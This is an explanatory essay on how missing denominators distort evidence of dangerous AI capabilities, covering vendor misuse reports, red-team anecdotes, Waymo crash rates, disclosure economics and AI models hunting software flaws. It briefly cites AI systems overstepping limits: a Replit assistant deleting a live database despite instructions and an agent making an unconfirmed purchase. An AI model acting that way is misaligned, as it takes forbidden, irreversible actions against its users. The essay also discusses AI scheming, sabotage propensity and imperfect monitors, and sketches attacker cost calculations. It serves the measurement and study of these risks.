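# Missing denominators in real-world evidence of dangerous AI capabilities

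## What is a missing denominator?

A missing denominator is a count of opportunities that nobody has published or that nobody made. In a rate such as three crashes per million miles, the crashes are the numerator and the miles are the denominator. Without the miles, a reader cannot tell whether a fleet has many crashes because it is dangerous or because it drives a lot. Public evidence about dangerous AI systems consists largely of numerators, such as software flaws that a model found, intrusions that a criminal carried out with a chatbot's help, and alarming episodes in a laboratory test. The number of attempts that produced them is often unknown.

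Suppose a security firm sets an AI model to look for flaws in 200 programs. The model makes one run, meaning one complete attempt, at each program. It finds a real flaw in six runs and nothing in the other 194. The firm then publishes a blog post about the six flaws.

The numerator is 6, the number of events reported, and the denominator is 200, the number of opportunities for the event. Dividing 6 by 200 gives 3%, an estimate of the base rate, which is how often the event happens per opportunity in a defined population, before anyone considers a particular case. The population matters because the same model would probably do better on 200 abandoned hobby projects than on 200 carefully maintained ones. Each of the 194 runs that found nothing is a null result, an attempt in which the effect looked for did not appear. A selection rule determines which results are made public, and the firm's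 rule was to publish the runs that found something.

Suppose a rival firm's model finds six flaws in eight runs. The rival could write almost the same post, with the same number in the headline, even though its model succeeds 25 times as often. Readers could not tell the two models apart from the posts, so a published success is weaker evidence of a system's ability when the failures are hidden.

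### Who writes the success stories

Much of the evidence comes from vendors, the companies that sell the AI systems or security products their reports describe. Anthropic has a team that investigates misuse of its Claude models. The company finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement team, intelligence partners and open sources, according to its *Threat Intelligence* page. Anthropic (2026) hoped that its September report would help other developers recognize similar patterns and give governments a clearer view of emerging threats. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) is also a collection of case studies.

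Anthropic has been open about how it selects examples. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) quotes a 2025 report in which the company's researchers wrote that they chose their examples "because they clearly illustrate emerging trends." They also called the examples representative of broader patterns. Both statements may be true, but they are different claims, and only people who have seen the unpublished cases can check the second. Another report by Anthropic (2025), published that August, similarly generalized from "several recent examples" to patterns that the company thought likely to be consistent.

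Vendors usually leave out how many accounts the investigators reviewed, how many people tried something similar and gave up, and how many cases they found but did not write up. Some of these omissions are reasonable, since a company has cause not to tell attackers how good its detection is and cannot count misuse it never noticed. Sometimes the numerator is uncertain too. In a case study of a scam network that advertised jobs in Cambodia, OpenAI estimated that the scammers may have dealt with hundreds of targets, but it described the full losses as unknown and could not verify the losses reported for individual victims. Defenders can learn from such a report what a scam operation looks like, but the report is not based on a random sample, so it does not show how common such operations are.

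Red-team anecdotes come from groups of testers whose job is to make a system fail or do harm, so that its makers learn of a weakness before others find it. AI companies, outside research groups and government bodies run such teams. The anecdotes are selected for bad behavior, because a tester who spends a week looking for it will naturally write up the occasion when it appeared. The write-up may omit how many prompts the tester tried first and how often the behavior came back.

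*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute, compares research on AI "scheming" with the ape-language research of the 1960s and 1970s. Scheming is the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that a system's developers did not intend. The chimpanzee Washoe, whose trainers had taught her sign language, signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Her trainers noted down impressive combinations like this without working out how often they would occur by chance. The excitement faded only after the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded and counted every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Summerfield and colleagues did not conclude that AI scheming is impossible or even unlikely, and they granted that most of the papers they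 reviewed give some statistics. But they objected that discussion then settles on the most striking transcripts, and they asked researchers to publish, beside each anecdote, how often the behavior occurred and under what circumstances.

Incident reports are the third source. Journalists, regulators, plaintiffs' lawyers and victims write them, usually to establish what went wrong and who was responsible. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions three well-known incidents. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it, OpenAI's Operator agent made a purchase that its user had not confirmed, and a New York City chatbot gave illegal business advice. Incident reports usually omit exposure, which is the amount of use or contact that could have led to a harm. Turning the Replit story into a rate would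 require the number of sessions in which the assistant could have deleted a live database. News stories rarely include such a figure, so the databases that collect them usually lack it too.

A missing denominator matters most when the count changes. Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (2026) that if reported AI harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often. But people may also be detecting more harms, reporting more of them, or using AI twice as much. Each explanation calls for a different policy, and the count alone is consistent with all of them. Santoro encountered the problem while advising a project that tries to classify AI incidents by how fast they are spreading, and he considers it the most important unsolved measurement problem in AI governance.

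### Four claims that one success may have to support

People cite a single success as evidence for at least four different claims. The table shows what each claim would need, in general and for the invented security firm.

| Claim | Denominator or comparison it needs | For the invented firm |
|---|---|---|
| The system can do it at all | No denominator; one verified success and a record of the help people gave | One flaw that the program's maintainers confirm |
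| It does it reliably | All runs at the same task under the same conditions, failures included | Many runs at each program |
| It happens often in the world | All opportunities in a defined population and period | Every program that anyone searches with such a model in a year |
| It would not have happened without AI | The same task, done by similar people without the AI system | What the firm's engineers find in the same 200 programs unaided |

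The claim in the top row can be established without a denominator. If nobody believed that a model could find a serious flaw in a certain program, one success shows that it can, even if 10,000 other runs fail. Researchers call this type of result an existence proof. It could be called into question if an engineer turned out to have pointed the model to the faulty line. Santoro's statement that a numerator without a denominator is uninterpretable is too strong for this claim.

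An existence proof shows that a system can do something, but not that it tends to. Summerfield and colleagues separate capability, the ability to perform an act, from propensity, the tendency to attempt it. A model may commit sabotage when testers instruct it to but never attempt it otherwise. Propensity is a rate, so it needs a denominator, which is the number of ordinary occasions on which the model could have misbehaved.

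A success rate alone does not measure reliability. The invented firm's 3% could come from either of two quite different models. One finds the flaw in the same six programs every time and never finds anything in the other 194. The other has a 3% chance of success on any program, so a second pass would find about six flaws again, mostly in different programs. An attacker who can run the model a hundred times should greatly prefer the second model, but a single pass over the programs cannot distinguish them. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure consistency by running an agent on the same task repeatedly. Their definition of reliability also includes how well an agent copes with small changes in its surroundings and whether its stated confidence matches its results. They tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

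How often something happens in the world depends on how often people try it and how often it works. A technique that succeeds in 90% of runs may cause no harm because nobody wants to use it. One that succeeds in 0.1% of attempts will produce a thousand victims if criminals make a million attempts. So even a carefully measured laboratory success rate doesn't settle the third claim. Nor would a thousand known victims show that a technique usually works, since it could fail almost every time and still produce that many.

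The last claim concerns uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI system than without it. No count of AI-assisted successes can establish uplift, even with a perfect denominator, because the people involved might have succeeded anyway. OpenAI found in its case studies that threat actors typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to the AI. Santoro makes the same point about medicine. A hospital that knew its rate of bad outcomes per AI-assisted decision would still need a controlled comparison with unassisted care to learn whether the AI had caused them.

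### Opportunities for what?

Even someone with access to every log must decide what to count. Santoro's main example is AI in healthcare, where he sees three plausible denominators. The narrowest is the single model output, which he calls an inference. This includes every prediction, risk score or flag the system generates, whether or not a clinician looks at it. A wider one is the assisted decision, in which the system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds. The widest is the patient encounter in which an AI system is active in any capacity.

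The choice of denominator can greatly change the reported rate. Suppose a hospital records six bad outcomes in a month with 1,000 patient encounters involving AI, 3,000 assisted decisions and 200,000 model outputs. The last figure is plausible because, according to Santoro, one hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs. The hospital could truthfully report six bad outcomes per 1,000 encounters, two per 1,000 decisions, or three per 100,000 outputs. If the software's maker then adds a background risk score that doubles the number of outputs, the rate per output halves even though patients are no safer.

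Santoro favors none of the three denominators outright. Encounters are the easiest to estimate from existing data, but they include both cases where AI drove the clinical judgment and cases where it hardly mattered. Outputs capture all of the system's activity, but no one can trace a patient's injury to a particular output using current hospital records. Assisted decisions are closest to the point where AI shapes care, but most electronic health records do not mark them, though better logging could in principle fix that. The same choice arises with chatbot misuse. An investigator could divide the number of successful scams by messages, accounts or people targeted, and each would give a very different impression of the danger.

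Denominators are missing for different reasons, and some will be much easier to recover than others. An AI company can count the accounts on its own service but may prefer not to publish the number. Santoro notes that nearly all of the largest American companies use software to track job applicants, but neither they nor the software's makers have to disclose how many individual hiring decisions AI shapes, so no public body has a total. Deepfakes (synthetic images, audio or video of real people) have no agreed unit to count. The unit could be the files people generate, the viewers who see them, or the settings in which a fake could do harm.

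### Driverless cars, where someone counts the miles

Distance driven has been the accepted denominator for road crashes for decades. Waymo, an American robotaxi company, publishes its cars' crashes together with the distance they have driven. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That is about 180 injury crashes over the whole distance, compared with about 1,020 expected for human drivers. Someone who had read only the 180 crash reports could easily have concluded that the cars were more dangerous than human drivers.

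The comparison requires crash counts and miles driven for both Waymo and human drivers. Waymo's crash counts come from reports that the US road-safety regulator requires, and the company supplies its own mileage. The human figures come from state police records and traffic statistics. To make the comparison fair, Waymo adjusts the human rate upward, because about 32% of injury crashes go unreported to the police. It also weights the human figures toward the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Crash rates differ greatly by location, and the human benchmark is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix but 6.71 in San Francisco.

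The choice of unit can also mislead. In 2022 the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, which comes to 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A robotaxi company counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing its rate with the national rate of crashes would make the robotaxis look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

Waymo has an obvious interest in the answer, so an outside check is useful. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did one in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body. They read the narratives in the federal crash reports and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of the crashes to the police. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between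 2021 and 2024, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure.

Companies that run driverless cars must report their crashes to NHTSA, the regulator, but not the number of vehicles they operate or the distance those vehicles travel, according to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. Waymo gives its driverless mileage voluntarily, but IIHS found that other companies do not. Its researchers counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise and 10 for Zoox but had no mileage from which to calculate a rate for either. Santoro calls driverless cars the one area of AI where the denominator problem largely does not exist. He gives the rules too much credit when he lists mandatory reporting among the sources that make both sides of the fraction observable.

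## How much does a success prove when failures go unreported?

A published success is strong evidence that a model is capable only if a similar success would have been unlikely to turn up with a less capable model. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another, and readers should multiply their earlier odds by it to get their new odds. Suppose a model finds flaws in either 10% or 1% of its runs, and a reader considers the two rates equally likely. If the model makes one run and finds a flaw, the likelihood ratio is 10, because that result is ten times more probable at the higher rate. The reader's odds therefore move from even to 10 to 1 in favor of the 10% rate.

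Now suppose that a security firm makes n runs and publishes a blog post whenever at least one of them succeeds. The reader sees the post but none of the failures. If each run succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the runs are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the chances of the next, all n fail with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case the firm has something to publish, so the post appears with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Dividing this figure for the higher rate, p1, by the same figure for the lower rate, p0, gives the likelihood ratio of the post:

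[1 − (1 − p1)^n] / [1 − (1 − p0)^n]

| Runs (n) | Chance of a post if the rate is 10% | Chance of a post if the rate is 1% | Likelihood ratio | Probability of the 10% rate, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 10 | 91% |
| 10 | 65% | 9.6% | 6.8 | 87% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 1.6 | 61% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | over 99.9% | 1.0 | 50% |

With ten runs, the post is still fairly good evidence for the higher rate. With 100, it is weak evidence, because the poor model also has a better than even chance of producing a success. With 1,000, it is no evidence, because both models would have produced one. As a rule of thumb, a success stops distinguishing the two rates once the number of runs approaches 1/p0, which is 100 here.

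The invented firm's model found flaws in six of 200 runs. If the firm announced only that its model had found a flaw, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.15 in favor of the 10% rate, which is very weak evidence. The full record of six successes and 194 failures favors the 1% rate by about 107 to 1, so the announcement alone would push readers slightly in the wrong direction.

Readers rarely know n, but they can still use the formula if they average the probabilities over the values of n they consider possible before dividing. Suppose 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 runs seem equally likely. The post then has a 69% chance of appearing at the higher rate and a 43% chance at the lower one, for a likelihood ratio of 1.6. Averaging the four likelihood ratios in the table instead, which gives 4.9, would be wrong because firms that make many runs are more likely to have something to post about, so the post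 is itself evidence that n was large.

If p0 is zero, no number of runs can produce a genuine success, so a single genuine success rules that hypothesis out however many failures go unreported. An existence proof therefore needs no denominator, but it does need good checks against false positives, which are reported findings that turn out not to be real. If each run has a 0.1% chance of producing a false positive that the firm's checks miss, a model with no ability has a 63% chance of producing at least one "success" in 1,000 runs.

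### The file drawer

In psychology, *The "file drawer problem" and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) described an extreme case of this problem, in which researchers repeatedly test for an effect that doesn't exist. By the usual standard of statistical significance, 5% of their studies will appear to find the effect by chance. If journals publish only those 5% and the other 95% stay in file drawers, every published study will report an effect that doesn't exist.

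Rosenthal proposed calculating how many hidden null results it would take to cancel the published finding. Each study's result is expressed as a Z, the number of standard errors it lies in the direction of the claimed effect. The "fail-safe number" is the square of the sum of the Zs from the k published studies, divided by 2.706 (the square of the 5% threshold, 1.645), minus k. It became popular because it is simple. According to Fragkos, Tsagris and Frangos (2014), in *Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis*, Rosenthal suggested that publication bias was unlikely to matter if the number exceeded 5k + 10.

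*The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference* (Scargle, 1999) identifies a flaw in this reasoning. Rosenthal's formula assumes that the hidden studies have an average Z of zero, but the high-scoring studies have been published, so the rest must average less than zero. Scargle imagined 1,000 studies of an effect that does not exist, of which researchers publish the top 50 and file away 950. The published studies have an average Z of about 2.06, and together they appear to have only about a 1 in 10^48 probability of arising by chance. Rosenthal's formula implies that it would take about 78 hidden studies for every published one to cancel this result, but there are only 19. For 50 published studies, that comes to about 3,900 hidden studies, or 15 times the threshold of 260, so the result would easily pass the test even though the effect does not exist.

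The same defense of a collection of impressive AI cases, that an implausible number of failures would have to be missing to change the conclusion, is only as good as its assumption about how the cases reached the collection. Scargle found that under almost any reasonable model of publication bias, a small number of lost studies is enough to produce a significant bias. Uri Simonsohn, writing on the blog Data Colada in 2017, called whether a literature is selective a bad question because the answer is always yes. Nobody publishes all their null findings, though some researchers publish some of them.

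In Rosenthal's extreme case, every finding published in the journals is false, whereas a software flaw that a program's maintainers have confirmed is real regardless of how many runs failed. Scargle's paper retells a story about Diagoras of Melos that fits the AI case better. Greek sailors who survived shipwrecks hung portraits of themselves in a temple to thank the gods, and people pointed to the portraits as proof of divine help. Diagoras asked, "where are they painted that are drowned?" The sailors in the portraits had survived, but his point was that their survival could not show whether prayer helped, since nobody had counted the people who prayed and drowned.

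### Bounds on an unknown rate

Sometimes a reader can put limits on a rate without being able to estimate it. The simplest case is a complete set of trials in which the event never occurred. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) was written for surgeons who were reporting no deaths or complications from new keyhole operations. It recommended the statistician Hanley's rule that if an event has not happened in n cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, which is a good approximation when n exceeds 30.

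This "rule of three" follows from the same expression as before. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no events in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A laboratory that runs a model 200 times and never sees it attempt sabotage can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1.5%. But in wide use, a rate of 1.5% would produce 15,000 attempts over a million similar occasions. If a laboratory reports "no sabotage observed" without giving n, readers can't calculate this upper limit, so a missing denominator undermines reassuring claims as well as alarming ones.

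The upper limit is a worst case, and some statisticians dislike its use as an estimate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends combining the trials with whatever else the analyst knows about the event, because deliberately cautious figures can backfire in later calculations. One reason, according to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, is that the pessimism compounds when an analyst combines several probabilities. If an attack needs three separate steps to work, multiplying three upper limits gives a number much more pessimistic than any single 95% limit. The rule of three is best for showing how little a short run of null results can exclude.

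A different method, called partial identification, applies when some outcomes are known and the rest are missing. The economist Charles Manski developed it, and Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, recommend it for work with databases of AI incidents. The analyst calculates the overall success rate under the two most extreme assumptions about the missing cases. Let r be the success rate among the reported cases and m the share of all cases that is missing. The overall rate is r(1 − m) if every missing case was a failure and r(1 − m) + m if every one was a success. The true rate lies between these two bounds, which always differ by m.

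Suppose the security firm releases the results of 60 of its 200 runs, including all six successes. The success rate among the released runs is 10%, but readers who don't know how the other 140 runs went can only conclude that the overall rate is between 3% and 73%. Most readers will find 73% absurd, because a firm with 140 more successes would surely have mentioned them. If they therefore assume that the hidden runs succeeded no more often than the released ones, the range narrows to between 3% and 10%. That is narrow enough to be useful, and it is clear that the lower limit comes from the data alone while the upper limit also depends on a belief about the firm's motives.

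When even the total number of runs is unknown, the analyst has to guess the largest plausible m. As m approaches 100%, the range of possible success rates widens to run from just above zero to just below one, so six confirmed flaws from an unknown number of runs are consistent with almost any success rate.

### When silence is bad news

The judgment that the firm "would surely have mentioned them" has a theory behind it, and two economists published versions of that theory in 1981. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller with a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are inside. He cannot lie about the number, because the buyer will count them later, but he may say as little as he likes. If he says "at least six," the buyer should conclude there are exactly six, since a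 seller with seven would have said seven and charged more. If he says nothing, the buyer should assume the box is empty.

Economists call this unraveling. The seller with the best product discloses, the second best is then the best of those who haven't disclosed, so he discloses too, and so on down. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but not misreport them. In equilibrium, the buyer assumes that anything withheld is unfavorable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything. If the buyer can absorb only k of the N pieces of data, the salesman shows the best k, and the buyer assumes that none of the others is better than the worst one shown.

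A vendor's case studies look a lot like those best k pieces. A vendor that sells a flaw-finding product, calls it reliable, and has logs of every run could give the success rate in one sentence. If it gives only examples, readers have reason to suspect that the rate would not have helped sales. The omission is evidence against the vendor's claim, so if the claim is that a model is dangerously capable, a missing success rate suggests that the model is less capable than claimed.

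The argument holds only if the seller knows the facts, the buyer knows that the seller knows them, and the seller can disclose them credibly at no cost. Buyers must also be as suspicious as the theory requires, which experiments can test. AI companies often don't meet these conditions, and the reader then has to weaken the inference.

The company may not know its own success rate. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, and Jung and Kwon (1988), in *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers*, studied managers who may or may not have information. Investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is ignorant or is hiding something, so managers with bad news stay silent too. Suppose half of all vendors have counted their runs, half have not, and in each group half the models are poor. Vendors that have counted and have good models publish their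 rates. Of every 100 vendors, 75 stay silent, and 50 of those have poor models. A silent vendor therefore has a poor model with probability 67%, up from 50% before any vendor published but well short of the 100% that full unraveling implies.

Large data sets make this worse, because a seller can leave out the disappointing observations and still have plenty to show. Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, found that sellers with a lot of data and a poor product gain by trimming their data until it resembles that of a seller with less data and a good product. Sellers with good products or little data lose, because they disclose everything and are still doubted. A firm that honestly reports finding six flaws in eight runs is doubted because other firms needed 200 runs to find as many. In Gao's model, this problem shrinks as buyers become more certain how much data the seller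 started with.

Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, studied a sender who runs one public experiment and can then run more in private, publishing only the results that help. They found that the private experiments damage the sender's credibility only if the audience is unsure how many the sender could have run. When the audience knows the maximum, the sender can run that many, even worthless ones, and publish them all to prove nothing is hidden. A vendor could do something similar by letting an outsider fix the number of runs in advance, much as medical researchers register trials before they begin.

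Disclosure can also be expensive or dangerous. Grossman recognized that unraveling stops when proving quality costs more than it is worth, and suggested that sellers could offer warranties instead. One of his examples is a lawyer who charges $1,000 for losing a case and $10,000 for winning it. A security vendor that charged only for confirmed flaws would pay for its own failed runs, and its customers would hardly need to know the success rate. A company reporting on criminals who misuse its model has no such substitute, and publishing how many attempts an attack took would tell other criminals what the attack costs.

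Finally, the seller has to know what the buyer wants to hear. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) discusses firms that stay quiet because they are unsure what their audience wants. An AI company that publishes a high success rate at hacking may alarm regulators but please customers who want a capable model. A low rate may do the reverse, so the company's silence is hard to read as either good or bad news.

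How much to infer when a source doesn't report failures depends on the case. The omission should count heavily against a vendor that advertises reliability and has the logs, but much less against an investigator who has described one criminal campaign and cannot know how many others went undetected.

### One success may be all an attacker needs

People who worry about AI misuse can fairly reply that a success matters even if the success rate is low. A verified success shows that the rate is above zero, and an attacker who can retry easily and recognize success may not need it to be much higher. If a model breaks into a bank after 99 failed attempts, those failures don't reduce the harm to the bank.

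If each run succeeds independently with probability p, an attacker who stops at the first success will need 1/p runs on average. If each run costs c, the expected cost per success is c/p. An attacker who wants a 95% chance of at least one success needs n runs, where (1 − p)^n = 0.05. When p is small, n is about 3/p, which is the rule of three solved for n.

| Success rate per run | Average runs per success | Runs for a 95% chance of success | Expected cost per success at $2 a run |
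|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 | $2,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 299 | $200 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 | $20 |

For an attacker who expects to steal $50,000, the $180 difference in cost between a model that succeeds in 1% of runs and one that succeeds in 10% hardly matters. This attacker can therefore ignore the success rate, which the published success left out. As runs become cheaper, even lower success rates become good enough. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic paper on how laboratories should release AI models, considers what happens as the cost of searching for flaws falls toward zero. Attackers then find a flaw whether or not anyone has disclosed it, and the defender's only remaining head start is access to a newer model than the attacker's.

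The success rate still matters to an attacker with less to gain. A scam that brings in $100 makes money with the 10% model but loses money with the 1% model. Small opportunities like this probably far outnumber large ones, so the success rate may have a big effect on the amount of crime even where it has little effect on the worst crimes. The argument from retries also assumes that the attacker can check results easily and fail without consequences, and that each run has an independent chance of success.

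Some results are easy to check, such as whether a program crashes or a stolen password works. But suppose every run produces a plausible report, and an engineer must spend $100 of time on each one to learn whether the flaw is real. The cost per success is then the cost of running plus checking, divided by p. For the 1% model this is $10,200, of which only $200 is for running the model. Precision, the share of reported findings that are real, then matters far more than the price of a run. Checking can be harder still in biology, where it may take weeks in a laboratory to test a model's instructions.

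Failures may also alert the target. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, and each failure carries a probability d that the defender notices and shuts the attacker out for good. The attacker's chance of ever succeeding is then p / [p + (1 − p)d]. If d is 10%, an attacker with a 10% success rate eventually gets in 53% of the time, while one with a 1% success rate does so only 9% of the time. With no risk of detection, as when an attacker searches a copy of a program on their own computer, both would succeed sooner or later. An attacker guessing at a company's live systems can be detected, so the base rate is very important there.

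The last assumption is that runs succeed or fail independently. Like the invented firm's 3%, a 1% success rate may come from a model that always succeeds on one target in a hundred and never on the rest. In that case, 299 runs against a single target chosen at random have a 1% chance of producing a success instead of 95%. The public is still at risk from attackers who don't care whom they rob, because they can spread their runs over many targets and find the weak ones. But more runs don't add to the risk for a particular hospital or power station that the model cannot break into. Repeated runs may also fail together because the model keeps making the same mistake.

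How much a success proves also depends on whether the runs are independent. If 100 runs on the same task would either all succeed or all fail, they amount to a single trial, and a success among them keeps the full likelihood ratio of 10. The formula therefore discounts a success too heavily when a firm has repeated much the same test, and it is most accurate when each run's outcome is independent of the others.

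### When selection hides danger

The selection rule discussed so far favors successes, which makes a model look more capable than it is. But many successes also go unreported. Criminals seldom advertise a method that is still making money. Companies that discover a break-in may keep quiet to protect their reputations, intelligence agencies classify what they learn, and victims can't report intrusions they never notice. Where most of the missing cases are of this kind, the published record makes AI look safer than it is.

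Defenders' own statistics can mislead even when they include a denominator, because an attempt's chance of being recorded can depend on its outcome. Suppose criminals make 1,000 AI-assisted attempts to break into company networks, of which 100 succeed. Defenders notice 80% of the failures, which are clumsy, but only 20% of the successes, which are quieter. Their records then contain 720 failures and 20 successes, a success rate of 2.7%, when the true rate is 10%. Waymo's upward adjustment of the human crash rate guards against the same kind of error.

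The rule of three also gives a weaker limit when detection is imperfect. If events occur at a rate of p per trial and a monitor catches only a share s of them, the chance that it catches none in n trials is (1 − sp)^n, and the upper limit rises from 3/n to 3/(sn). A laboratory whose monitor reports no sabotage in 1,000 runs can claim a rate below 0.3% if the monitor is perfect, but only below 0.6% if it misses half of all sabotage. If nobody knows how much the monitor misses, the null results set no upper limit.

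Sellers can have reasons to hide harm from their products and to publish the results in which no harm occurred. Dai and colleagues give the example of the painkiller Vioxx, whose manufacturer, Merck, delayed releasing data from trials that linked the drug to heart problems. For an AI company, however, a dangerous capability is also an impressive one, so whether it prefers to publish or to keep quiet may depend on whom it is trying to impress.

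Competition gives a laboratory another reason to keep quiet. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, considers a laboratory that has found verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability in its own model. A public warning helps defenders prepare, which the laboratory values because an industry-wide accident would hurt it too. But rivals can infer from the warning that the laboratory may have made a technical advance, and may speed up their own research. Ding's motivating case is Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software.

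A laboratory that is further ahead has more to lose if a rival speeds up, so it is more likely to keep a dangerous discovery secret. Suppose, using invented numbers that satisfy Ding's equations, that issuing a warning is worth 2 units to a laboratory and that a rival responds to half of all warnings by accelerating. An advanced laboratory loses 2 units when this happens and a less advanced one loses 1, so their expected losses from a warning are 1 and 0.5. Preparing the report also takes effort, equally likely to be anything from 0 to 5 units. An advanced laboratory will publish if this effort is below 1 unit, a 20% chance, and a less advanced one will publish if it is below 1.5, a 30% chance. If advanced laboratories make 60% of the dangerous discoveries, they issue only half of the warnings, and 76% of all the discoveries stay secret.

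Ding's paper is theoretical and does not estimate how many findings real laboratories withhold. Ding acknowledges that public records cannot show whether Anthropic's announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule. Still, the model gives a reason to distrust the number of warnings as a measure of danger. If a government subsidy raised the value of issuing a warning from 2 units to 2.5, the laboratories in this example would publish 30% of their dangerous discoveries instead of 24%. The public would see a quarter more warnings, even though dangerous discoveries were no more common.

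## How often do AI models find real software flaws when they look?

Heelan's *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, a 2025 blog post by a security researcher, describes an AI model's search for software flaws and includes the failed runs. Heelan had earlier found a flaw by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. It was a "use-after-free," in which a program keeps using memory it has already released. An attacker can sometimes exploit this to take over the machine. To see how often OpenAI's o3 model would find the same flaw, Heelan gave it about 3,300 lines of code, told it to look for use-after-free flaws, urged it to report nothing rather than a false positive, and ran the request 100 times.

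The model found the flaw in 8 runs. In another 66 it concluded that the code had no bug, and Heelan counted 28 reports as false positives. (His figures add up to 102, and he doesn't explain the extra two.) So 8 of the model's 36 bug reports, or 22%, were correct.

Two older models did worse. Claude Sonnet 3.7 found the flaw in 3 of 100 runs and Claude Sonnet 3.5 in none. Heelan saw a two- to threefold improvement from Sonnet 3.7 to o3, but 8 and 3 successes are so few that two equally good models would differ by at least that much about one time in five. By the rule of three, Sonnet 3.5's 100 failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 3%, the rate observed for Sonnet 3.7.

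Heelan then made the task harder by giving o3 about 12,000 lines of code, and it found the known flaw only once in 100 runs. But among the other outputs he noticed a report of a similar flaw he had not known about, now listed as CVE-2025-37899 in the public catalog of software vulnerabilities. He estimated the signal-to-noise ratio at about 1 to 50.

A headline saying that an AI model had found an unknown flaw in Linux would have been true, and one success is enough to show that this is possible, even without a count of the attempts. The full record also shows how much help the model had. Heelan had chosen a part of the kernel where he had already found flaws, he had told the model which type to look for, and he could recognize a real one when he read the report. Replying to a comment on his post, he argued that if there is some way to verify the answers, "it doesn't matter if the LLM generates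 99% nonsense." That is right when the answers are easy to check, but Heelan admitted that he might not have read every report carefully enough to spot its best ideas.

### A thousand runs at OpenBSD

Models have improved a lot since then. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software. This program, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let them fix flaws in their software before attackers had similar models. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published the technical evidence on the day of the announcement, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*.

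The first example is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It lets an attacker crash any OpenBSD machine that responds over TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps in the data that the other side has acknowledged. An attacker can send an acknowledgement so far outside the valid range that the arithmetic wraps around. OpenBSD then deletes the only item in the list, tries to attach a new item to the one it just deleted, and crashes.

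Carlini and colleagues reported that the run that found this flaw cost under $50, but it was one of a thousand runs that together cost under $20,000. They pointed out that the $50 figure makes sense only in hindsight, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. Anyone planning a similar search would have to budget for the unsuccessful runs too.

The $20,000 price is too high for one flaw, because the same thousand runs produced several dozen other findings. If "several dozen" means 40, the average is about $500 per finding, though the others were less serious. Anthropic's researchers also asked each copy of the model to concentrate on a different file, starting with the files the model had ranked as most likely to contain a flaw, so perhaps only a few of the thousand runs looked closely at the file containing this flaw. The model's chance of finding the flaw when it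 examined that file could therefore have been far higher than one in a thousand.

A test on about a thousand open-source projects gives a better-defined rate. The researchers ran the model once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points, the places where a program takes in outside data. They graded the worst crash the model could cause from tier 1 (a basic crash) to tier 5 (complete control of what the program does next).

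| Model | Crashes at tiers 1 and 2 | Crashes at tiers 3 and 4 | Tier 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 250 to 275 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 595 | a handful | 10 |

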